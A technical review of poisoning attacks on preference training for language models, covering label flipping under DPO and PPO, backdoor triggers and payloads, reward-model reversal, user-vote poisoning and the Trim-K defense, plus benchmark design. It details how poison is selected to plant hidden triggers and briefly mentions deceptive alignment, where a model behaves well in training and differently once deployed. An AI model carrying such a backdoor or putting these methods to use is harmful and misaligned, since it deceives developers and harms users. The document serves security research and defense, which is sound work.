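Poison that is easy to insert may not survive later training. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean DPO or PPO reduced the success rate of an SFT backdoor to nearly zero, but the strongest pretraining backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors* survived clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. The payloads may explain the difference. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which the later training taught it to refuse. The payload in *Agentic Backdoors* was a shell command, which the later training did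 little to discourage. An attacker whose payload conflicts with a developer's safety training therefore has a reason to poison the later stages, even if SFT data is easier to reach.

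## What does flipping preference labels do to a model?

Flipping a label trains a model toward the response that people liked less. In the simplest kind of policy, each flip adds a fixed vector to the training gradient, whatever the policy has learned so far. An attacker who knows these vectors can look for a few flips that add up to a desired change. The exact theory holds only for this simple policy. In experiments on language models, though, carefully chosen flips usually have a larger effect than random ones.

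### The effect of one flip under DPO

A log-linear policy describes each response by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and learns one weight per feature. The probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta\cdot f(x,y')}}$$

where $f(x,y)$ is the list of features, $\theta$ the list of weights, and the sum runs over all possible responses.

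Let $\psi = f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l)$ be the feature difference between the chosen and rejected responses. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the sums cancel. If the reference model has weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the quantity inside DPO's sigmoid is

$$m = \beta\,\psi\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

With the correct label, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ and its gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\psi$. Flipping the label reverses the sign of $m$, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-m)$ and its gradient $+\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\psi$. The flip therefore changes the gradient by

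$$\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\psi + \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\psi = \beta\,\psi$$

because $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$ always sum to one. The current weights enter only through $m$, which has dropped out.

Suppose the two features are helpfulness and praise for Brindle. The chosen response scores (0.8, 0.1) and the rejected one (0.2, 0.9), so $\psi$ = (0.6, −0.8). With $\beta = 0.5$, flipping the label should add (0.30, −0.40) to the gradient.

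| Weights minus reference weights | $\sigma(m)$ | Gradient, correct label | Gradient, flipped label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | (−0.15, 0.20) | (0.15, −0.20) | (0.30, −0.40) |
| (2.4, −3.2) | 0.88 | (−0.04, 0.05) | (0.26, −0.35) | (0.30, −0.40) |
| (−2.4, 3.2) | 0.12 | (−0.26, 0.35) | (0.04, −0.05) | (0.30, −0.40) |

Training subtracts the gradient, so flipping the label lowers the weight on helpfulness and raises the weight on praise for Brindle. The gradients for the original and flipped labels vary greatly with the weights, but their difference does not.

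### Choosing flips that add up

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved this result and used it to restate the attacker's problem. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so the flips must cancel the gradient $g^\dagger$ that the clean data would produce at those weights:

$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta\,\psi_i = -g^\dagger$$

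Here $F$ is the set of flipped pairs. The loss is a sum over pairs plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference weights. The penalty ensures that training can converge to only one solution.

If $g^\dagger$ were (−0.6, 0.8), flipping two pairs like the one above would cancel it exactly. Real datasets have thousands of different pairs and hundreds of features, and the attacker can flip each pair only once. Finding the fewest vectors that add up to a given target is a sparse approximation problem. This version is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

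If every feature vector has norm at most 1, a single flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so the attack needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. Yang and colleagues also give tests that can prove that no set of $K$ flips will work, but an attack may be impossible even when the tests don't rule it out.

Their experiments used Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a public dataset of comparisons, with features from a small frozen language model. In the main comparison, they picked 7 of 50 pairs at random, set the target to the policy that flipping those 7 labels would produce, and ran two search methods, both of which found all 7 pairs. The resulting policy was 0.224 away from the clean one, about 19 times its distance from the target.

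This was an easy test because the target was reachable by design. Closeness to the target was also weak evidence of control, since it barely changed at settings where one of the methods failed to find the right flips. This is probably because different flips in such a small dataset can produce similar policies.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) tested one of the methods on a harder target, the reverse of what the clean policy had learned. On three datasets of 6,000 pairs, flipping 5% of the labels left 67% to 70% of the required gradient shift unmatched, while flipping 30% left 10% to 17% unmatched. An attacker who can flip only a few labels may therefore be able to push a policy in a chosen direction without being able to choose the final policy.

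### Random and selected flips

In the log-linear setting, the choice of which labels to flip matters a great deal. In a larger experiment in the same paper, flipping 48,000 of 160,000 SHP labels at random produced a policy with a KL divergence of 0.041 from the clean one. Flipping the same number of selected labels produced a divergence of 0.289, about seven times as large.

Earlier experiments found a smaller advantage in language models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced RankPoison in *RLHFPoison*. It selects flips that should make a model's answers longer without making them less safe. They flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset, trained a reward model on it, and trained LLaMA-7B with PPO.

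| Training labels | Average answer length (tokens) | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | n/a | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison flips | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The "random" flips all came from pairs in which the rejected response was longer, so the comparison understates RankPoison's advantage over flipping labels in pairs chosen entirely at random. But RankPoison needed access to the whole dataset, and at a poisoning rate of 1% it did no better than the "random" flips.

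Wang and colleagues also tried a backdoor, using a common question word as the trigger. The backdoored model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of questions with the trigger and 54% of those without it. A second clean training run would have shown how much of that 54% was due to chance.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tested DPO on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Their main attack flipped labels and added a trigger to the prompts. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers to prompts with the trigger were after five passes over the data.

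| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the pairs, about 212 of them, worked as well as poisoning 4% at random. That attack used a trigger, which an annotator who can only flip labels can't add. Without the trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels, even when they selected which ones, to match flipping 50% at random.

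They conclude that DPO is easier to poison than PPO, which they say needs at least 4% poison. But they took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr's earlier experiments and didn't rerun those with their own models and settings. Random poisoning of DPO also took about 4% to have a clear effect, so much of the difference comes from choosing which pairs to poison. Rando and Tramèr had tried choosing pairs for PPO by the reward gap between the two responses, and it hadn't helped. The algorithms may therefore differ mainly in how much an attacker gains from choosing the pairs.

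The best pairs to poison also depended on the model. Llama 2's top pairs barely overlapped with Mistral's or Gemma's, and those two models shared only 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who can't inspect the target model may lose much of the advantage of choosing which pairs to poison.

A lower $\beta$ made the poisoning more effective, even though each flipped label then shifts the gradient less. A lower $\beta$ also shrinks the gradients from correct labels and lets the policy move further from the reference model before the loss levels off.

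### How few flips could be enough?

If the effect of a set of flips depends only on the sum of their vectors, an attacker can get the same effect from a smaller set with the same sum. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, worked out how many flips this could save for a reward model with fixed features and a linear output.

Let $p_0$ list the probability that honest annotators prefer the first response in each pair, and let $p_A$ list the probabilities after some existing attack. The matrix $\Phi$ has one column per pair, containing its feature difference. The cheapest attack with the same effect is the list $p$ that solves

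$$\min_p \|p-p_0\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi(p-p_0)=\Phi(p_A-p_0),\quad 0\le p\le 1$$

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. It has one equation per feature and one unknown per pair, so the attacker has more freedom when pairs greatly outnumber features. In synthetic data, savings appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

The analysis also gives a lower bound on an attack's cost. Let $d$ be the projection of $p_A-p_0$ onto the row space of $\Phi$, which is the part that affects the reward model. Every attack with the same effect costs at least $\|d\|_2^2/\|d\|_\infty$, where $\|d\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry of $d$. This holds because every such attack has inner product $\|d\|_2^2$ with $d$, and that inner product is at most the attack's cost times $\|d\|_\infty$.

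The assumptions favor the attacker, who knows the data and features and can set each label's probability to any value. The developer is also assumed to minimize the expected loss exactly. In practice a pair often has only one label, so Kusaka and colleagues round the solution to either flip each label or leave it unchanged.

They then tried the method on language models, training Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B with DPO. They started from the 5% of labels that RankPoison flipped and looked for a smaller set. The method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, and 20% to 30% fewer on one of about 161,000. It did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset with fewer training pairs than features.

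On the largest dataset, the reduction in flips came partly from a weaker attack. RankPoison made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 55% longer than the cleanly trained model's, but the smaller set of flips made them only 27% longer. On the two Llama models, the smaller set retained about four-fifths of the effect. A benchmark that reported only the number of flips saved would miss this loss.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds preference pairs rather than flipping labels. It assumes that rewards are linear and that the attacker knows the whole training setup and can write response pairs with any desired feature difference. For DPO, and for RLHF with a KL penalty, the target and reference policies must both be log-linear. Without the penalty, RLHF converges to a policy that always gives the same response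 to a prompt, so the target policy must do the same.

For DPO, they prove that the attacker must add at least about

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\epsilon}\Big)^2 - N$$

pairs, where $\theta^\dagger$ are the target weights, $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $N$ is the number of existing pairs. For RLHF, they give numbers of pairs that would be enough. They conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference.

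This doesn't settle which method is safer on a large dataset, because the DPO lower bound subtracts $N$, the number of existing pairs. With $\lambda = 1$, a distance of 100, no permitted error and 42,000 existing pairs, the bound is negative and rules nothing out. Yang and colleagues cite the same work as showing that an attacker needs more new pairs as the dataset grows, but only upper bounds grow with the dataset. An upper bound gives a number of new pairs that is enough, and fewer might also be enough.

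### One user with upvotes and downvotes

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from their users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who can write prompts and rate the answers but can't edit the answers or the training data. The user writes a prompt that sometimes gets the model to produce a false answer, then upvotes that answer when it appears. The upvote acts like a wrong label, but the user also chooses the prompt.

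The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open chatbot, and KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from ratings of individual responses instead of comparisons between pairs. A few hundred ratings were enough to make the model repeat an invented fact in contexts unlike those of the attack. Hillel and colleagues also used ratings to plant false financial news and to make the model write insecure code. The attack also worked with DPO.

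To find the upper limit of such an attack, they gave the attacker direct access to the data and poisoned 200 of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the falsehood on 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it on 93% of open ones. Its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine capability check would have missed the attack.

One user would rarely supply a tenth of a large company's feedback, so a test of this threat should keep the number of malicious votes fixed while adding many more honest ones.

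### A defense that ignores the labels

Flipping a pair's label reverses its feature difference $\psi$ but doesn't change its length. A developer can therefore calculate how much harm each label could do without knowing which labels are honest. Trim-K, a method from Yang and colleagues' paper on robust DPO, removes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible effect. A softer version gives those pairs less weight.

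The guarantee covers every possible set of up to $K$ flips among $N$ pairs. The average gradient on the trimmed data differs from the gradient on the full clean data by at most

$$B + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $B$ is the error from discarding honest pairs and $\delta$ is the largest effect, $\beta\|\psi\|$, among the pairs that remain. Dividing this by the curvature of the loss limits how far the final weights can move. The guarantee requires a log-linear policy, weights that stay within a bounded region, positive curvature in every direction of training, and a $K$ at least as large as the true number of flips.

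The guarantee is weak when many labels are flipped. If every pair had the same possible effect $s$, the paper's formula would bound the gradient error at $0.15s$ for 5% flips but $1.03s$ for 30%. The average clean gradient can't be longer than $s$, so at 30% the error could be as large as the whole gradient.

The table shows how far each method's policy ended up from the clean policy after 30% of the SHP labels were flipped, measured as KL divergence over 100 candidate responses per prompt (lower is better). The "largest-effect" attack flips the same pairs that Trim-K removes. The "targeted" attack selects flips that together produce a chosen change.

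| Training method | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty on moving the weights | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO designed for random label noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DPO designed for shifts in preferences (WDPO) | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

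Trim-K worked very well against the attack that matched it, but it made the targeted attack slightly worse. The penalty provided most of the protection against targeted flips, and trimming reduced the remaining distance by only 9%. WDPO did better still. The method designed for random noise was the best against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, so a benchmark that flips labels only at random could lead users to choose the wrong defense.

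Even without an attack, the penalty moves the policy 0.069 away from the clean one. In smaller runs with 5% flips, every method that used the penalty ended up further from the clean policy than ordinary DPO did. Few attackers will control 30% of the labels, so the results at 5% are probably the better guide for most developers.

### How far the theory applies to language models

For a neural network, a flip changes the DPO gradient by

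$$\beta\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

This formula is exact, but the vector now depends on the current weights, so it changes during training. Flips that add up to the desired shift at one set of weights may not do so at another. The loss gradient can also be zero at many points, so canceling it at the target doesn't ensure that training ends there. Under RLHF, the effect must also carry over from the reward model to the policy.

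Yang and colleagues also tested the defense on a neural network with eight hidden units on top of frozen features. Under a targeted attack that flipped 30% of the labels, the pattern was the same as before. Ordinary DPO ended up 0.213 from the clean policy, Trim-K alone 0.297, the penalty alone 0.141, and the two together 0.115. Recalculating each pair's possible effect during training reduced the combined defense's distance to 0.106. But this network only assigns probabilities to existing responses, so the test can't show whether an attack would change what a chatbot says.

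The experiments on full language models support the idea that it matters which labels are flipped. Kusaka and colleagues' smaller sets of flips also kept some of their effect when DPO changed the model's features. But these results don't extend the proofs to full language models. Benchmark designers could use the log-linear theory to find strong attacks, but they would have to train the language model to check whether the attacks work, and they couldn't treat the minimum number of flips as a safety margin.

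## What should a benchmark of label flipping measure?

A benchmark of label flipping should measure whether the flips changed which responses a model prefers and whether they changed what it writes. PoisonBench, the main suite for preference data, measures only what the model writes. It is still the best starting point because it tested the same attacks on 22 models and reported enough raw counts for readers to check some of its scores.

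### PoisonBench's two tasks

Fu and colleagues built two tasks, and only one involves label flipping. In content injection, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the chosen response to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and the labels stay the same. In alignment deterioration, the attacker swaps the chosen and rejected responses to make the model less helpful, honest or truthful, or worse at following instructions. In both tasks, the attacker also adds a short, ordinary question to the prompt as a trigger, so a labeler who can only rank responses couldn't carry out even the alignment deterioration attack.

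Content injection poisons about 4,800 training pairs, or 3% of the 160,800 in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Alignment deterioration poisons about 3,100 pairs, or 5% of the 61,966 in UltraFeedback, which scores every response on the four qualities above. Alignment deterioration therefore poisons a larger share of its dataset but fewer pairs.

Fu and colleagues chose to swap pairs whose responses were close in overall quality but far apart on the specific quality under attack. On average, the swapped responses differed by about 2 points out of 5 on that quality, but by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on the total of all four qualities. Honest annotators would probably disagree about many such pairs, which makes the swaps hard to spot. They ran no comparison with randomly chosen pairs, so it is unclear how much this selection helped the attack.

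### What the scores mean

For content injection, PoisonBench defines attack success (AS) and a stealthiness score (SS) as

$$\text{AS} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{SS} = 1 - |f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}|$$

Here $f_{\text{trigger}}$ and $f_{\text{no trigger}}$ are the shares of the poisoned model's answers that mention the target with and without the trigger, and $f_{\text{clean}}$ is the share for its clean twin. With the trigger, the poisoned Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla in 485 of 8,552 answers. Its clean twin did so in 5, so AS is (485 − 5)/8,552, or 5.61%.

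The same model's stealthiness score was 99.53%, which means that mentions of Tesla without the trigger changed by 0.47 percentage points, or about 40 answers. Since the clean twin had only 5 mentions, the poisoned model must have had about 45, nine times as many. When a clean model rarely produces the payload, a stealthiness score near 100% is weak evidence that the poison stays hidden.

In some models the trigger hardly mattered. Yi-1.5-9B's mentions of Tesla rose by 0.41 points with the trigger and 0.39 without it. Llama-2-13B's mentions of Starbucks rose by 25.2 points with the trigger and 16.2 without, so only 9 points of its "attack success" depended on the trigger. A better score would be

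$$\text{trigger effect} = (p_1 - p_0) - (c_1 - c_0)$$

where $p$ is the poisoned model's payload rate, $c$ is the clean twin's, and the subscripts mark prompts with (1) and without (0) the trigger. PoisonBench's formulas use a single rate for the clean twin, so they can't show whether the added question changes a clean model's answers too. That is a minor worry when counting mentions of Tesla. It matters more for helpfulness, because an extra question can change what a helpful answer looks like.

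Average scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model, replace frequencies for measuring alignment deterioration. Attack success is therefore the number of points by which the triggered model scores below its clean counterpart, rather than an attack success rate in the usual sense.

### Results across models and poison budgets

Average attack success in content injection ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9% for Qwen-1.5-14B. Model size had no consistent effect. In the Qwen-2.5 family, success was 8% at 0.5 billion parameters, 78% at 14 billion and 54% at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, it fell from 2.3% at 6 billion to 0.7% at 9 billion.

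Results varied just as widely within a single model. The same attack on Llama-3-8B had a success rate of 5.6% for Tesla and 86.1% for Trump. When Fu and colleagues tried eight different triggers for Tesla, success ranged from 5% to 97% on Llama-3-8B and from 2% to over 99% on Qwen-1.5-14B. Qwen was more vulnerable with six of the triggers and Llama with the other two, so a ranking of models based on one trigger may not hold for another.

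In alignment deterioration, the average loss ranged from 13 to 33 points. Larger models often lost more points, but their clean twins also scored higher. The Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters lost 36 points of helpfulness, and the one with 14 billion lost 53. As a share of the clean twin's score, those losses were 78% and 82%, and the three sizes in between lost 75% to 80%. This comparison assumes that zero is a meaningful bottom of ArmoRM's scale. A benchmark should therefore report the clean and poisoned scores as well as the difference.

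Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poison in content injection from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relationship. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fitted equation is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the share of poisoned pairs. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behavior, but this equation suggests otherwise. At 0.1% poison, it predicts about 6 mentions in 8,552 answers, compared with 5 for no poison. It also predicts that every answer will mention Tesla at 5.2% poison, so the relationship can't continue much beyond the range they tested.

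### What PoisonBench leaves open

PoisonBench compares five algorithms but leaves out PPO and explicit reward models. With Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, the average loss ranged from 23 points for IPO, a DPO variant meant to reduce overfitting, to 30 for DPO itself. rDPO, another variant designed to tolerate randomly flipped labels, still lost 29 points.

The use of ArmoRM is a more serious problem. The attack reverses UltraFeedback's scores for qualities such as honesty, and the evaluation measures the same qualities with ArmoRM outputs that are named after UltraFeedback and were probably trained on it. A poisoned model could therefore score badly because it had learned to write the kind of answers that score low in UltraFeedback, whether or not people would find it less honest. A second judge trained on other data would help, as would human ratings of a sample of answers.

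PoisonBench, which Fu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, reports one score for each model and attack, with no repeat runs. They tested content injection on 8,552 prompts, so chance variation in the answers should be small, but single runs don't show how much the scores would change with another training seed. The models are also old, with the newest dating from 2024. All the main runs used LoRA, and no model exceeded 32 billion parameters.

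Its test of a defense also doesn't control for the amount of training data. Keeping only the tenth of the preference data that a filter rated highest cut the loss of helpfulness on Llama-3-8B from 48 points to 8, but keeping a random tenth might also have weakened the attack.

### Preferring the payload without writing it

A model can learn a poisoned preference and still seldom act on it. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and trained two models on the dataset with DPO. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the payload was a negative opinion of AI. Like PoisonBench's content injection, this attack controlled the text of the responses as well as the labels.

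| | Pythia-2.8B, before | Pythia-2.8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the attacker's response is more probable | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that get the payload | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

Wu and colleagues would have misjudged the attack if they had measured only the models' preferences or only their answers. The attack looked almost perfect on both models when judged by preferences, but Qwen's answers showed little sign that the model had learned from the poison.

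The comparison doesn't fully explain the gap, because the preference test used training pairs and the generation test used new prompts. The models may have memorized the training pairs without learning a general dislike of AI. Or they may have learned the general preference but still assigned higher probability to other answers than to either response in a pair, which DPO allows. To distinguish these explanations, a benchmark also needs to measure preferences on new pairs and generation on the training prompts. If a model ranks the attacker's response higher in new pairs but rarely writes anything like it, memorization can't explain the gap.

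*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which studies label flips without an attacker, provides a precedent for reporting preference accuracy and text quality separately. It measures how accurately a policy distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, and uses language models to judge the text the policy generates. As the share of flipped labels rose, accuracy fell fastest for DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model.

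### Fixed and varied triggers

Poison can also work with triggers that never appeared in training. In one PoisonBench experiment, every prompt stated a year, and Fu and colleagues poisoned only the pairs with the two latest years. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low, at 28 and 32, for the next two years, which were not in the training data. Fu and colleagues call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and differently once deployed. A simpler explanation is that the model learned the cutoff date in its training data.

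Rewording the usual trigger question weakened the attack much more, reducing its effect on Llama-3-8B's helpfulness from 48 points to between 2 and 19, depending on the wording. How well a backdoor generalizes therefore depends on what the new trigger has in common with the old one.

It also depends on how varied the triggers are in training. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared one fixed rare token with up to 2,000 different angry sentences as triggers. The payload was a harmful answer to a violent request. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.2-3B with a 10% poison budget.

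| Triggers in training | DPO, seen triggers | DPO, unseen triggers | PPO, seen triggers | PPO, unseen triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed token | 80.0% | 45.8% | 70.3% | 49.4% |
| 2,000 varied sentences | 81.7% | 81.2% | 74.5% | 75.4% |

A test that used only the seen triggers would have found little difference between the two attacks. On unseen angry sentences, the varied attack did much better with both algorithms.

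The 45.8% for the fixed token, however, is how often the model gave harmful answers without its trigger, because the unseen triggers are angry sentences that don't contain the token. Some of those answers may have nothing to do with the poison. Dutta and colleagues don't report a clean twin's rate on the same prompts, so the size of the varied attack's effect is also uncertain.

Their false trigger rate has a similar problem. It comes from 200 prompts: 50 violent requests, 100 ordinary ones and 50 ordinary ones with an angry sentence added. The varied DPO attack scored 26%, which could mean that the model complied with nearly every violent request or that it often gave harmful answers to ordinary ones, so these groups need separate rates. Dutta and colleagues also used poisoned data in both SFT and preference training, so their results don't show the effect of the preference data alone.

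### How much do honest annotators disagree?

The effect of an attack is hard to interpret unless we know how much the model would change if different honest people had labeled its data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases where one person rated similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 19.9% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to a greeting.

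The figure for PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, was 35.7%. That overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning. On the three equivalent pairs, about 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

These results show that honest errors can lean in one direction. The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts as less harmful on average, so ordinary noise could make a model more permissive, as some attacks do. Random flips wouldn't reproduce this effect. The results aren't rates of label flipping, though, since an annotator can change a score by 15 points and still prefer the same response.

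Most preference datasets can't provide a baseline, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. A benchmark would have to collect new labels. The simplest approach would be to have a second group of honest annotators relabel the data, train another model on their labels, and measure how far it differs from the model trained on the original labels. An attack with a smaller effect than this difference would be hard to distinguish from a change of annotators.

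### A fair test

A test of label flipping should use the same text in every run so that only the labels vary. The trigger should therefore be something that already occurs in the prompts, such as a topic. The payload should be easy to count without a judge model. For example, the benchmark's creators could add a mention of the coffee brand Brindle to one randomly chosen response in each of several thousand pairs. The original labels would then favor the response that mentions Brindle about half the time, and flipping labels on prompts about the trigger topic could raise that share for the topic.

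Five sets of labels would separate the main explanations for a change in behavior.

| Labels | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Original | The clean twin's behavior |
| From a second group of honest annotators | The effect of ordinary disagreement |
| Random flips anywhere | The effect of damaging labels without a plan |
| Random flips on prompts about the trigger topic | The effect of choosing the prompts |
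| Selected flips on the same topic | The added effect of choosing the best pairs |

The three sets with flips should have the same poison budget. Yang and colleagues kept the budget equal in their tests of robust DPO, but their main measure, distance from the clean policy, doesn't show whether a model's answers got worse.

A benchmark should train on each set of labels with both DPO and a reward model followed by PPO, starting from the same clean SFT model. Kusaka and colleagues note that the two methods have the same optimal policy in theory. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues show that flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount for both DPO and a linear reward model. If the same flips have different effects in practice, the likely causes are errors in the reward model, the responses PPO samples, or differences in how long and how strongly each method optimizes the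 policy.

To limit differences in training, researchers should tune both methods on the original labels and then keep the settings fixed. They should report each policy's KL divergence from the SFT model, because a method that barely changes the policy will look robust to any attack. They should also state how many of the PPO prompts concern the trigger topic, since this affects whether a backdoor can reach the policy.

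For every policy, the benchmark should report preference accuracy and generation separately:

- **Preference accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the attacker's preferred response higher. Researchers should measure it on the flipped training pairs and on new pairs, with and without the trigger. For PPO, they should test the reward model in the same way.
- **Generation** is the share of the policy's own answers that contain the payload. The tests should cover the training prompts, new prompts with familiar wordings of the trigger, held-out wordings, closely related topics, and prompts without the trigger. The clean twin should answer all the same prompts.

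A test with 200 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points when the true rate is near 50%, and 1,000 prompts reduce it to about 3. Adding prompts doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so each condition also needs several runs with different seeds.

With three seeds, one model and one poison budget, the design requires 15 DPO runs, 15 reward models and 15 PPO runs. If DPO and reward-model runs take two GPU-hours each and PPO runs take ten, as in the rough estimate for a larger suite, the total is 210 GPU-hours, or about nine days on one GPU. Collecting the second set of human labels could easily cost more than the computing.

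## How can a reward model carry a backdoor?

A reward model carries a backdoor when a trigger makes it score the worse of two responses higher. Users never see its scores, so poisoned preference pairs must first teach the reward model to reverse its ranking, and the policy must then learn the behavior the attacker wants from the reversed scores. In the experiments so far, poisoning the reward model is usually easy, but the policy often fails to learn the behavior.

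Rando and Tramèr write the attacker's aim for the reward model as two inequalities:

$$r_\phi(p,\,y_l) < r_\phi(p,\,y_w)$$

$$r_\phi(p+\text{trigger},\,y_l) > r_\phi(p+\text{trigger},\,y_w)$$

Here $p$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the response an honest annotator would choose, and $y_l$ is the one they would reject. Under the first inequality, the reward model ranks the two responses normally on ordinary prompts. Under the second, it reverses that ranking when the trigger is present.

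### Reversing the reward model

In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the payload was compliance with any harmful request. They poisoned 0.5% to 10% of about 42,500 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and trained reward models from two sizes of Llama-2. The table shows how often each reward model gave the harmless response the higher score in about 2,200 test pairs.

| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
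|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Accuracy without the trigger barely changed, so a developer who ran only the usual test would have noticed nothing. 212 poisoned pairs were enough to push accuracy with the trigger below 50%. Six other trigger strings gave similar results.

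Raising the poison rate above 5% added little, probably because there was little left to gain. A reward model that normally ranks 74% of pairs correctly would score 26% if the trigger reversed every ranking, and the 7B model already scored 28% at 5% poison.

Accuracy doesn't show how many correct rankings the trigger reversed, because the trigger can also correct wrong ones. At 5% poison, the 7B model's accuracies with and without the trigger are consistent with it having reversed the correct ranking on anywhere from 46% to 72% of all pairs. Rando and Tramèr's plots suggest a figure toward the top of that range. The more confidently a poisoned model ranked a pair correctly without the trigger, the more confidently it tended to rank it wrongly with the trigger.

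### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr then trained 7B and 13B policies with PPO, using the 7B reward models. They tested each policy on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring, so any difference in scores had to come from the answers.

The backdoor appeared in both policies at 5% poison and grew stronger at 10%. Because of this threshold, the paper calls RLHF "surprisingly robust" to the attack. It suggests that RLHF tolerates malicious labels because it already has to tolerate honest disagreement among annotators. That can't be the main reason, since the reward model learned the trigger from only 0.5% poison. Most of the resistance must come from the second step, policy training.

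The reward model's accuracy doesn't explain the threshold either. Between 4% and 5% poison, its accuracy with the trigger fell only from 30.4% to 28.2%, yet the policy went from no visible backdoor to a clear one. PPO reused the reward model's prompts, so more poison gave the policy more triggered prompts to learn from as well as a more confident reward model. Training for two passes instead of one made the attack work at 3%, but less well than one pass at 5%, even though it exposed the policy to the trigger more often (about 2,550 times instead of 2,130). This suggests the strength of the reward model's scores matters too.

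A narrower backdoor also needed less poisoned data. When all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, a 3% poisoning rate was enough, but the effect mostly stayed within that topic. Reinforcement learning helped the attacker in one respect, because the PPO models complied with triggered requests on new topics, while models trained on the same poisoned data with SFT alone didn't.

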